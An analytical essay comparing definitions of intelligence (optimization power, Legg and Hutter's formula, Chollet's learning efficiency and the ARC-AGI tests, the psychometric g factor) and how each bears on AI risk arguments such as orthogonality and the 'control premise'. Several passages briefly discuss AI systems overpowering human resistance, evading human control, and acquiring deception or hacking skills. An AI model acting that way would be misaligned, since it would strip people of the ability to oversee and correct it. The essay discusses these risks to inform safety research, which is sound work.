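An observer usually has to infer how an agent ranks outcomes from the same behavior that the ranking will be used to score. Hanson noted that, without some limit on which preferences to consider, any behavior could count as optimizing some preference. For example, any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so whatever sequence comes up, an observer could attribute 30 bits of optimization power to a mind that wanted exactly that sequence.

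Yudkowsky's solution is to attribute a goal only if doing so shortens the full description of what happens. Stating which sequence the mind wanted takes 30 bits and saves 30, so attributing that goal doesn't shorten the description. But the short statement "Deep Blue is trying to win" lets an observer predict how many different games will end. An observer can use some of the evidence to infer what an agent wants and how powerful it is, then test both guesses on the rest. Without such a test, the observer couldn't tell whether a chess program that keeps losing is a weak player or a strong one trying to lose.

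Researchers have since tried to make the idea more rigorous. In his review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott compared several proposed measures and asked whether optimization could have a general theory like Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures text and pictures in the same unit, bits. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues defined maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random. The observer can supply the goal or search a set of candidate goals for one that fits. They proved that the measure has several desirable properties, gave algorithms for computing it, and tried the algorithms in small experiments.

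This measure addresses the problem of inferring goals but does not replace optimization power, since a system can pursue a goal consistently and still achieve very little. *Defining optimization*, a statement of one group's research problems, reports that optimizing systems still have no accepted formal definition. Yudkowsky never expected anyone to calculate exact optimization power for real-world problems. He regarded it as an ideal that practical measures could approximate, so forecasters have no number to track from year to year.

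### What becomes of the orthogonality thesis

The formula works the same way for any ranking the agent might have, whether it puts flourishing people or paperclips first. If "intelligence" means optimization power, the orthogonality thesis is therefore close to true by definition.

In the coin example, the agent is equally satisfied with half of all possible outcomes, so it can never score more than one bit. High optimization power cannot be combined with that goal, which means the orthogonality thesis does not hold exactly. A defender of the thesis can reply that the same agent would score highly if it had a more demanding goal. This reply is reasonable, but it concerns what would happen if someone changed the agent's goal without changing its abilities, and whether anyone can do that depends on how the agent works.

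Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target without making it any worse at reaching targets. A robot whose job is to move a vase to one spot will move it to another if someone alters a few entries in the robot's memory. No such change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different part of it. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells.

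The definition of optimization power does not settle whether highly capable AI systems are more like the robot or the tree, but evidence could. Researchers could change a system's goal and test whether it keeps its skills. If abilities and values develop together, as Mitchell believes they do in people, a large change of goal should damage the abilities too. The definition also leaves open which goals training tends to produce and whether a given system has a stable ranking of outcomes at all, so these questions need evidence too.

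### The charge of assuming large effects

Some critics say that describing advanced AI as a "really powerful optimization process" assumes the danger that the risk argument is supposed to establish. The phrase suggests something that transforms its surroundings, but a system can solve problems without doing that. A program can test millions of wing shapes in a simulator and report the best one without any goal concerning real aircraft. An agent might want to disturb the world as little as possible, in which case greater intelligence would help it have less effect. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a vastly intelligent AI with a power source and all kinds of sensors but no means of affecting anything outside itself. It could not steer the world, so defining intelligence as steering would seem to make it unintelligent.

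Yudkowsky partly answers this by distinguishing power from intelligence. When a reader of *Optimization* objected that amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent by this standard, Yudkowsky replied that the man would lose power, and that he must be very intelligent if he could still get what he wanted. Yudkowsky also focused on power because refusing to call a machine intelligent does not make it less dangerous, as with the energy-burning machine that Mitchell and Russell argued about.

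The critics are right that the formula can be applied to wing designs as well as to states of the world, and that a high score for designing wings implies nothing about the ability to steer the world. The control premise requires a machine that can determine outcomes people care about, even when they resist. If "superintelligence" means a machine with more of that power than all of humanity, then almost by definition people could not control it. The standard argument would then use "intelligence" in a single sense, but it would depend almost entirely on the claim that such a machine is a realistic prospect. Success in a simulator supports that claim only to the extent that it carries over to a world where people can fight back.

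## Intelligence as success at goals in many environments

Optimization power measures one result at a time, whereas other definitions describe a lasting ability to reach goals. Müller and Cannon quote three that matter for the risk arguments. Bostrom takes "intelligence" to mean roughly the "capacity for instrumental reasoning". Russell judges an entity's intelligence by how likely its actions are to "achieve what it wants". Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Müller and Cannon treat all three as versions of instrumental intelligence, but the definitions don't clearly distinguish between two kinds of success.

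### Own goals and assigned goals

Suppose Ana wants only coffee and a seat in the sun each morning, and she gets them almost every day. Ben wants to cure malaria and fails for thirty years. He could easily get coffee and a sunny seat, but Ana would not know how to start working on a cure. Taken literally, Russell's definition makes Ana the more intelligent of the two, because her actions are more likely to achieve what she wants. She would count as even more intelligent if she wanted only the seat, because that goal is easier to achieve.

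Ben is more intelligent in the sense that he would do better at most goals someone might assign to both of them. Bostrom's definition fits this sense because it treats intelligence as a capacity, which can go unused. He adds that intelligent planning can serve "any goal". Russell offers his definition only as a rough one, and he could repair it by comparing agents that want the same thing.

A machine may always achieve its goals only because they are modest. Judging the danger it poses requires knowing what it could achieve if it had a goal that people would resist, so arguments about AI risk have to use the second sense of intelligence.

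### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, robots and chess programs. IQ scores were unsuitable because they only compare a person with other people. A dog would not understand a goal explained in words, so Legg and Hutter used the animal trainer's method of rewarding success.

In their framework, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

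The formula combines an agent's success in every such environment into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
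- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

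There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favor simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. With these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do well on average.

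Intelligent agents can still fail in particular cases. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Each "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when the man responds to "yes" by shooting the player. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say "no" to that note and live. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, because saying "no" does badly in simpler environments, which carry more weight. The measure is therefore less vulnerable to luck than a score for a single outcome.

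Legg and Hutter compare several agents to show how the formula works. Deep Blue scores very low because it excels at chess but is useless elsewhere. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher, since many environments have some regularity it can exploit. A program that plans two steps ahead scores higher still. For example, it will climb a playground slide to get the reward for sliding down, while a shortsighted program stays at the bottom to collect a small reward for resting.

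AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward, has the highest possible score. The scale therefore extends far above human performance. But no computer can run AIXI, and nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

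A toy case with three environments shows how much the weights matter. Agent A collects the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the other two. Agent B collects nothing in the first and the full reward in the other two.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Reward for B | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weights if the lengths are 1, 2 and 3 bits | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | A 0.5, B 0.375 |
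| Weights if the lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | A 0.125, B 0.75 |

A leads in the first case and B in the second, although neither agent has changed. The lengths depend on the reference machine, which works like a programming language. A language designed for board games might describe chess in one short command but take many pages to describe the weather, while a language designed for meteorologists might do the opposite.

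Legg and Hutter point out that K is nearly independent of this choice. Any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to every description. Those bits hardly matter in a description a million bits long, but the formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. In the toy case, a change of two bits reversed the ranking.

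Hutter later helped to prove that the problem is serious. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. For the policy of doing nothing, their proof uses an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives zero reward forever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment an enormous weight.

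AIXI itself goes wrong if it starts with such weights. It will do nothing as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing nothing, and it will never discover its mistake, because doing nothing produces no evidence about what would happen if it acted. Leike and Hutter could push AIXI's score on another machine close to the minimum by choosing a bad enough policy for it to be stuck with. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

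These reference machines are contrived, so a defender can reasonably ask for a natural one. Leike and Hutter considered allowing only machines that need a short program to translate to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. They also report that the mathematician Markus Müller looked for a natural choice in 2010 and did not find one.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second, and another does the reverse. Neither agent therefore does at least as well as the other everywhere, so every ranking requires a decision about which environments matter most.

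*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. Giving the most weight to situations that machines are likely to face would suit the risk arguments better, because the control premise concerns success in a world with people, computers and power stations, regardless of how long a program is needed to describe that world. Forecasters could choose such weights openly, and critics could then dispute them.

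### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Leike and Hutter also mention that a program could score almost as high as AIXI by storing a table of AIXI's early actions, provided that later rewards count for little. François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, would not call such a program intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

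Chollet's main example is chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and probably could have learned many other things. That inference doesn't work for a chess program. He thinks people who call the program intelligent are confusing it with the process that produced it, since the intelligence was in the engineers' work.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks. A fair comparison has to account for a system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had), and how different the new tasks are from those it practiced. For example, if a Portuguese speaker and a Korean speaker learn Spanish equally well from the same lessons, the Korean speaker has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense, because she started with less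 relevant knowledge.

Legg and Hutter also thought that coping with a hard problem immediately shows experience rather than intelligence. Their formula favors fast learners, because slow ones miss rewards while they learn. But an agent that already knows what to do scores at least as well as one that has to work it out, and Chollet's controls are meant to distinguish between these agents.

Both kinds of ability matter for safety. A machine that had memorized every known way to break into a computer would be dangerous even if it could learn nothing more. Learning efficiency becomes important when defenders do something new.

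### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to measure this kind of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge close to what people are born with, such as a sense of objects and number.

Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, have risen rapidly. In 2025, the best entry in the annual competition scored 24 percent on hidden puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent in the results released on December 4, 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system reached 91.25 percent.

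ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that the agent sees a grid and a list of legal moves but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need when they first play. A perfect score means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

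The best score verified by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, rose from 0.51 percent at launch to 7.78 percent in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with a setup that preserved its reasoning. The scale stops at the human baseline, so the test cannot measure how far a system surpasses people. ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

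These results show that AI systems can now handle unfamiliar puzzles and games very well, but the tests don't fully measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes during a game but doesn't account for how much training it had beforehand. The foundation's technical report on the previous year's competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), found that the reasoning of leading models still depended on the knowledge their training had covered. Hiding the test puzzles prevents a system from memorizing the answers but not from practicing on thousands of similar puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, also found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

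*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the worry that the tests measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Faisal reports, however, that ARC Prize's team thinks the planning, memory and exploration that the games require also contributed to AI's recent mathematical proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis. But success in mathematics does not guarantee success in the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, when it scored under 8 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

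### Agents and their tools

That low score puzzled OpenAI. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports much better results from the same model when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and older material was condensed as the record grew long. The official setup had discarded the reasoning after every move. Zeng and colleagues went further by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With their software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, compared with 13.33 percent in the official test. Some of the improvement came from rerunning low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result.

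Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and compare it to the ability of a battery, a wire and a socket to light a bulb together, which is lost if any part is removed. Similarly, a person's or machine's ability to do a task usually depends on language, tools, other agents and surroundings, and may disappear when these change.

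The ARC-AGI-3 results support this view. Faisal and ARC Prize give the following scores for the standard setup and for one that uses the developer's own memory features:

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 percent, so the choice of setup affects which model comes first. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defends its standard setup as the fairest way to compare models.

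Some help comes closer to doing the task for the model. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using software that people had tailored to one game, scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Chollet argues that a truly general AI should not need people to prepare it for each task. A memory that works for any game is more like the notebooks people use to help them think.

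Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is so closely tied to particular contexts and tasks that different agents' intelligence cannot be placed on a single scale. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence requires. Researchers can compare two models with the same tools, as long as they say which tools they used, just as an engineer can compare two batteries by connecting each to the same wire and socket.

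Risk assessments should test a model with the best tools that someone could realistically give it. A model tested with a poor memory could look harmless shortly before a change of settings makes it far more capable. Comparisons with humans should also account for the tools and help people have, since a machine that outperforms one person working alone may not outperform a well-equipped organization.

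### Whether these abilities are independent of goals

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from outside the agent. A tester can reward the same agent first for making paperclips and then for curing malaria, so the agent can score highly without being tied to either goal. If "intelligence" means success at assigned goals, the orthogonality thesis is therefore close to true by definition, as it is when "intelligence" means optimization power. Müller and Cannon stress that the goal must also stay fixed as the agent becomes more capable. AIXI meets this condition because it can't revise what it is rewarded for.

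But the orthogonality thesis concerns final goals, and the formula favors agents with one particular final goal, to get as much reward as possible. Such an agent makes paperclips only as a means to reward. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that seeks as little reward as possible. This agent plans as well as AIXI but gets the lowest score of any agent. A highly intelligent machine that ignored the reward and aimed only to make paperclips would also score badly in most environments.

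Universal intelligence is therefore not independent of an agent's own final goals. A defender of the thesis should appeal instead to the planning ability behind the score. AIXI and its twin have the same ability and opposite final goals, a combination that should be possible if the thesis is true. But they are mathematical ideals, and it might not be possible to swap the goals of real systems so cleanly.

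The thesis is less secure if "intelligence" means learning efficiency, because what an agent wants affects what it tries and therefore what it learns. A machine that wants only to count the sand on Boracay has no obvious reason to study chemistry. A defender can answer that Chollet's measure concerns how well the machine would learn chemistry if someone set it the task. A capable machine might also realize that better boats and cameras would help it count, and study whatever it needed to build them.

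However, a system must be fairly capable before it can reason that way, so its goals may matter most early in its development. If its goals give it no reason to explore, it may not acquire the general skills that make later learning fast. Efficient learners might therefore tend to have goals that encourage exploration, such as curiosity. That would limit the orthogonality thesis but offer little reassurance, because a curious machine can still be indifferent to people.

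ARC-AGI-3 does not settle this, although ARC Prize (2026) describes the games as rewarding "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". An agent that works out how to finish a level is finding a way to do what its testers want, which is little evidence of what it would pursue for its own sake. Researchers could test the connection more directly by training systems of the same design toward different goals and measuring how quickly each learns unrelated skills. If systems with narrow goals consistently learned more slowly after equal amounts of training, that would be evidence against the orthogonality thesis for this kind of intelligence.

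## Intelligence as the general factor in test scores

Psychologists who study mental tests use "intelligence" to mean a general factor in people's scores. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" was responsible. His symbol for it, g, now names the factor that statistically accounts for the positive correlations among a population's scores on different tests. Legg and Hutter's formula can score one agent in isolation, whereas g describes how members of a group differ from one another and can be found only by comparing many people.

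### How psychologists derive g

Two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 if they show no tendency to rise and fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. Factor analysis summarizes such correlations by looking for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce them.

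Suppose that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles all correlate with one another at 0.49. The simplest model divides each score into a part that depends on g and a part that belongs to that test alone:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + specific part

The scores and g are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people spread around the average. The number λᵢ (lambda) is the test's loading, which is its correlation with g. The specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, so two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings:

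λ₁λ₂ = λ₁λ₃ = λ₂λ₃ = 0.49

The only positive solution is a loading of 0.7 on every test. Someone two standard deviations above average in g will therefore score, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above average on each test. The square of the loading is the share of the variance (the spread of scores) that g accounts for, which here is 49 percent. The other 51 percent comes from skills specific to the test and from luck.

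A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible, including the variance specific to each test. For these three tests, that sum captures (1 + 0.49 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or 66 percent, of the total variance. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable, even when the correlations are identical.

With three tests, the one-factor model can fit almost any data, because it has three loadings to fit three correlations. A fourth test adds three correlations but only one loading. Spearman worked out that if four tests share just one factor, then, for example, r₁₃ × r₂₄ must equal r₁₄ × r₂₃, where r₁₃ is the correlation between tests 1 and 3. His early data came close to this pattern, but larger and more varied data did not, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth*.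 Psychologists responded by adding factors below g. In people, g usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in test scores.

### The same correlations without a general ability

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity in the mind that causes the pattern. Factor analysis establishes only the pattern. Shalizi points out that when a set of measurements are all positively correlated with each other, every one of them must, as a matter of algebra, have a positive loading on the leading factor. He analyzed ten attributes of car models and found a leading factor that roughly measured how big a car was. It correlated positively with everything except gas mileage, including price, weight and horsepower, but no hidden "bigness" causes a car to have a high price and a long wheelbase. The psychologist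 Eric Turkheimer, writing in Cato Unbound (2007), adds that positive correlations do not even show that one factor is enough to describe the scores.

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realized by 1914 that the test data could be explained without a general ability. He imagined that each test draws on many small elements of the mind, which he called "bonds". They might be inherited traits, pieces of information or habits of thought.

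Suppose there are 10,000 such elements, and that being strong in one has no connection with being strong in another. Each test draws at random on 49 percent of them and adds up the person's strengths. The correlation between any two tests then follows from counting:

1. Each test uses 4,900 elements.
2. A second test also uses about 49 percent of those, so the two tests share about 2,401.
3. Their correlation is the shared number divided by the number each test uses: 2,401 ÷ 4,900 = 0.49.

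More generally, the correlation is √(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of elements that the two tests use. A factor analysis of these scores would again find one factor with a loading of 0.7 on every test, although no single ability produces the scores. Each element that a test uses contributes 1/4,900 of its total, and only about 1,176 elements contribute to all three tests.

Shalizi ran a version of this model with 11 tests, 1,000 simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for only one factor. The 48 percent figure was high by chance, since the average over a thousand repetitions was 29 percent.

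Thomson's critics doubt that his model gets rid of general ability. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that an element that can help on any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson replaced one g with thousands. He also objects that hard problems often require steps in a certain order, and that using more elements at once cannot supply that order. The number of quantities still matters, because if one ability underlies all the scores, improving it will raise them all, whereas in Thomson's model improving one element would make almost no difference to any of them.

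Test scores alone cannot settle the dispute. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although the models imply very different accounts of how the brain works. Shalizi concedes that his simulated scores fit a single factor better than real ones do, and he doesn't offer his model as a serious account of thought. In *g, a statistical myth*, a LessWrong forum discussion of his essay, one reader replied that his argument would be more convincing if he had a credible theory that fitted the data without anything like g. One candidate is mutualism, which holds that separate abilities help each other to grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier.

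### "A thousand times human intelligence"

Whatever its cause, g describes differences within a population. If everyone were equally good at arithmetic, arithmetic scores could not correlate with other scores, so arithmetic would not contribute to g even if people used it every day. A factor is also of little use for predicting the abilities of individuals far outside the population it came from. Shalizi's size factor, for example, summarizes how cars differ but would be of little use for predicting how a container ship handles.

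Another difficulty is that multiples of an IQ depend on how the scale is set. Test makers traditionally rank people by their scores and then convert the ranks to IQs, which follow a bell curve with a conventional average of 100 and standard deviation of 15. A thousand times the average IQ would be 100,000, or 6,660 standard deviations above average. If the convention set the average at zero instead, a thousand times the average would still be zero. The highest-ranked of about eight billion people would have an IQ of roughly 195, and a higher score would not correspond to any rank among people.

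Newer methods estimate ability from the difficulty of the questions someone can answer, so their scales can continue past the best human. The research organization Epoch AI uses such a method to combine AI models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Capabilities Index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 forum essay, explains why this method does not produce a true unit of ability. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a particular S-shaped curve as its ability rises. On this curve, going from 27 to 50 percent takes one unit of ability, and going from 50 to 88 percent takes two. Another curve might fit the results equally well but space the models differently. The zero is also arbitrary. OpenAI's GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on the index and later 150 because Epoch had changed the scale.

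"A thousand times" can have an exact meaning when it refers to odds. A program that beats another in 99.9 percent of coding contests has odds of about a thousand to one, but according to the essay, this does not make it a thousand times better at coding. For the control premise, the odds of winning a struggle against people would be more informative than any distance on an IQ scale. Those odds depend on the kind of struggle and on each side's resources, neither of which is part of g.

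### A general factor in AI models

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They compared the models on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialized knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. They had expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

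This factor is stronger than g in people, partly because the tests were long and models don't get tired or distracted. The tests were also more alike than those in a good test battery for people, since none of them involved spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning skill that comes from training on similar material. Chollet also attributes high scores to such training.

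Later studies found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer's figure is 90 percent, but he had complete results for only 19 models on five benchmarks, and he used principal component analysis, which tends to give higher percentages. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same method to a wider range of benchmarks and attributes about half the variance to the leading component. The choice of tests also matters. An earlier study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, and the *ADELE technical blog* cites the disagreement with Ilić and Gignac as an example of the effect of covering the relevant abilities too narrowly. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, who analyzed more than 4,000 models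 in *AI Cartography* (2026), warn that overall leaderboard scores also contain substantial measurement noise.

Several things other than a general ability could produce these correlations. One is size, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Bigger models tend to do better at everything, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined 19 reasoning tasks and found that the average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he adjusted for size. Before the adjustment, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared, but after it, his preferred analysis found two factors of similar strength. He considers the dominant factor a proxy for size.

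His own results only partly support that interpretation. The dominant factor also disappeared when he left out size and adjusted only for the S-shaped relation between ability and scores. Size accounted for less than half of the variation in the factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is about average for human tests. Some general tendency therefore remains among models of similar size.

Release dates matter for a similar reason. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but notes that including models from very different years raises such figures, because almost any test would rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. When Krakauer removed the overall trend of improvement, the leading component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, but all the correlations remained positive. He also argues that models are becoming more specialized, because the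 share on four of the benchmarks fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released after September 2024. But the later group had only four models, too few to establish a trend.

Developers' choices could also explain the correlations. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent", that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all.

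Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent case in a weaker second component. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding at the time. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence, and suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not prepared them for.

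The answer matters for the risk arguments because, in the deep case, a company that trained a model only to do better AI research might also unintentionally make it better at deception and hacking. In the contingent case, dangerous skills would be more likely to need their own training, which would give people more opportunity to notice and prevent them.

### Defining AGI by human abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a measurable definition. According to Krakauer, an AI system meets their definition if it has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and uses them at least as well. They based their list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarizes decades of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory places g at the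 top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow skills at the bottom. Ilić and Gignac count about 16 broad abilities in a recent version, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems, short-term memory, visual processing and mental speed.

A list of scores for separate abilities can reveal weaknesses that a single score can obscure. For example, a model with vast knowledge but almost no memory for new events could still have a high average.

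However, psychologists use "general" differently. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai argue that AGI should refer to the positive correlations among AI systems' scores, since general intelligence is found in people at every level of ability. On that view, even weak models could have AGI. The disagreement is largely about wording, because Hendrycks and colleagues could rename their standard "human-level versatility" without changing its content.

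A more serious objection is that the theory comes from research on how people differ. Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that all the test takers have to the same degree, so a list of abilities built from human scores may leave out things that every adult can do but a machine cannot. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 forum post, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which makes it difficult to place both on one scale of ability. The list may also omit abilities that people lack, such as running thousands of copies of oneself. Because the standard is a well-educated adult, meeting it does not show how far a system exceeds people.

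### Circularity, values and history

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) collect the main criticisms of general intelligence as a measure of people and argue that many definitions of AGI inherit them. One criticism is that the concept is circular, as in the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 statement that "intelligence is what the tests test". More specifically, Shalizi argues that psychologists accept a new intelligence test if it correlates with the old ones, then cite the correlations among tests as evidence for g. In one of his simulations, a factor accounted for 56 percent of the variance in five imaginary tests with random positive correlations. When he dropped the test that fitted worst, the figure rose to 68 percent.

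Defenders of g reply that it predicts things outside the tests, including education, job performance and health, as Krakauer notes. They also point out that g factors from separately built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. The evidence from prediction is the better answer, because the correlation might exist only because test makers share an idea of what an intelligence test looks like. But successful prediction doesn't require a single cause. Shalizi suggests that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, and it would be absurd to treat that score as a measure of a single trait.

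Another reply is to treat g as shorthand for how well someone does on a group of tests, without claiming that it causes anything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this a "deflationary" view. It largely avoids the objection of circularity, but a summary of past scores gives no reason to expect that a machine that did well on those tests would do well at something else, such as evading human control.

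Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They hold, citing Stephen Cave and others, that people who define or measure a thick concept inevitably build values into it. For instance, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most "economically valuable work", which implies that other work counts for less. These values affect safety as well as fairness, since a test set made up of school and professional exams won't measure skill at manipulation.

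The critics whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite also consider intelligence testing racist and ableist. They argue that teachers' expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype affect some groups of test takers differently from others, and that standardized tests ignore how disabled people perform in their wider social setting. Defenders of the tests answer that IQ predicts later outcomes in the same way for different groups. Shalizi considers this answer mistaken and cites work by the psychologist Roger Millsap. If two groups differed in an underlying ability and a test measured it without bias, they should generally need different formulas for predicting outcomes from scores, so identical formulas don't prove that a test is fair.

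These criticisms leave the correlations intact but show that the same score can mean different things in different groups. The problem is at least as serious when researchers compare people with machines, as Chollet's chess example illustrates.

### Goals and ability as a correlation

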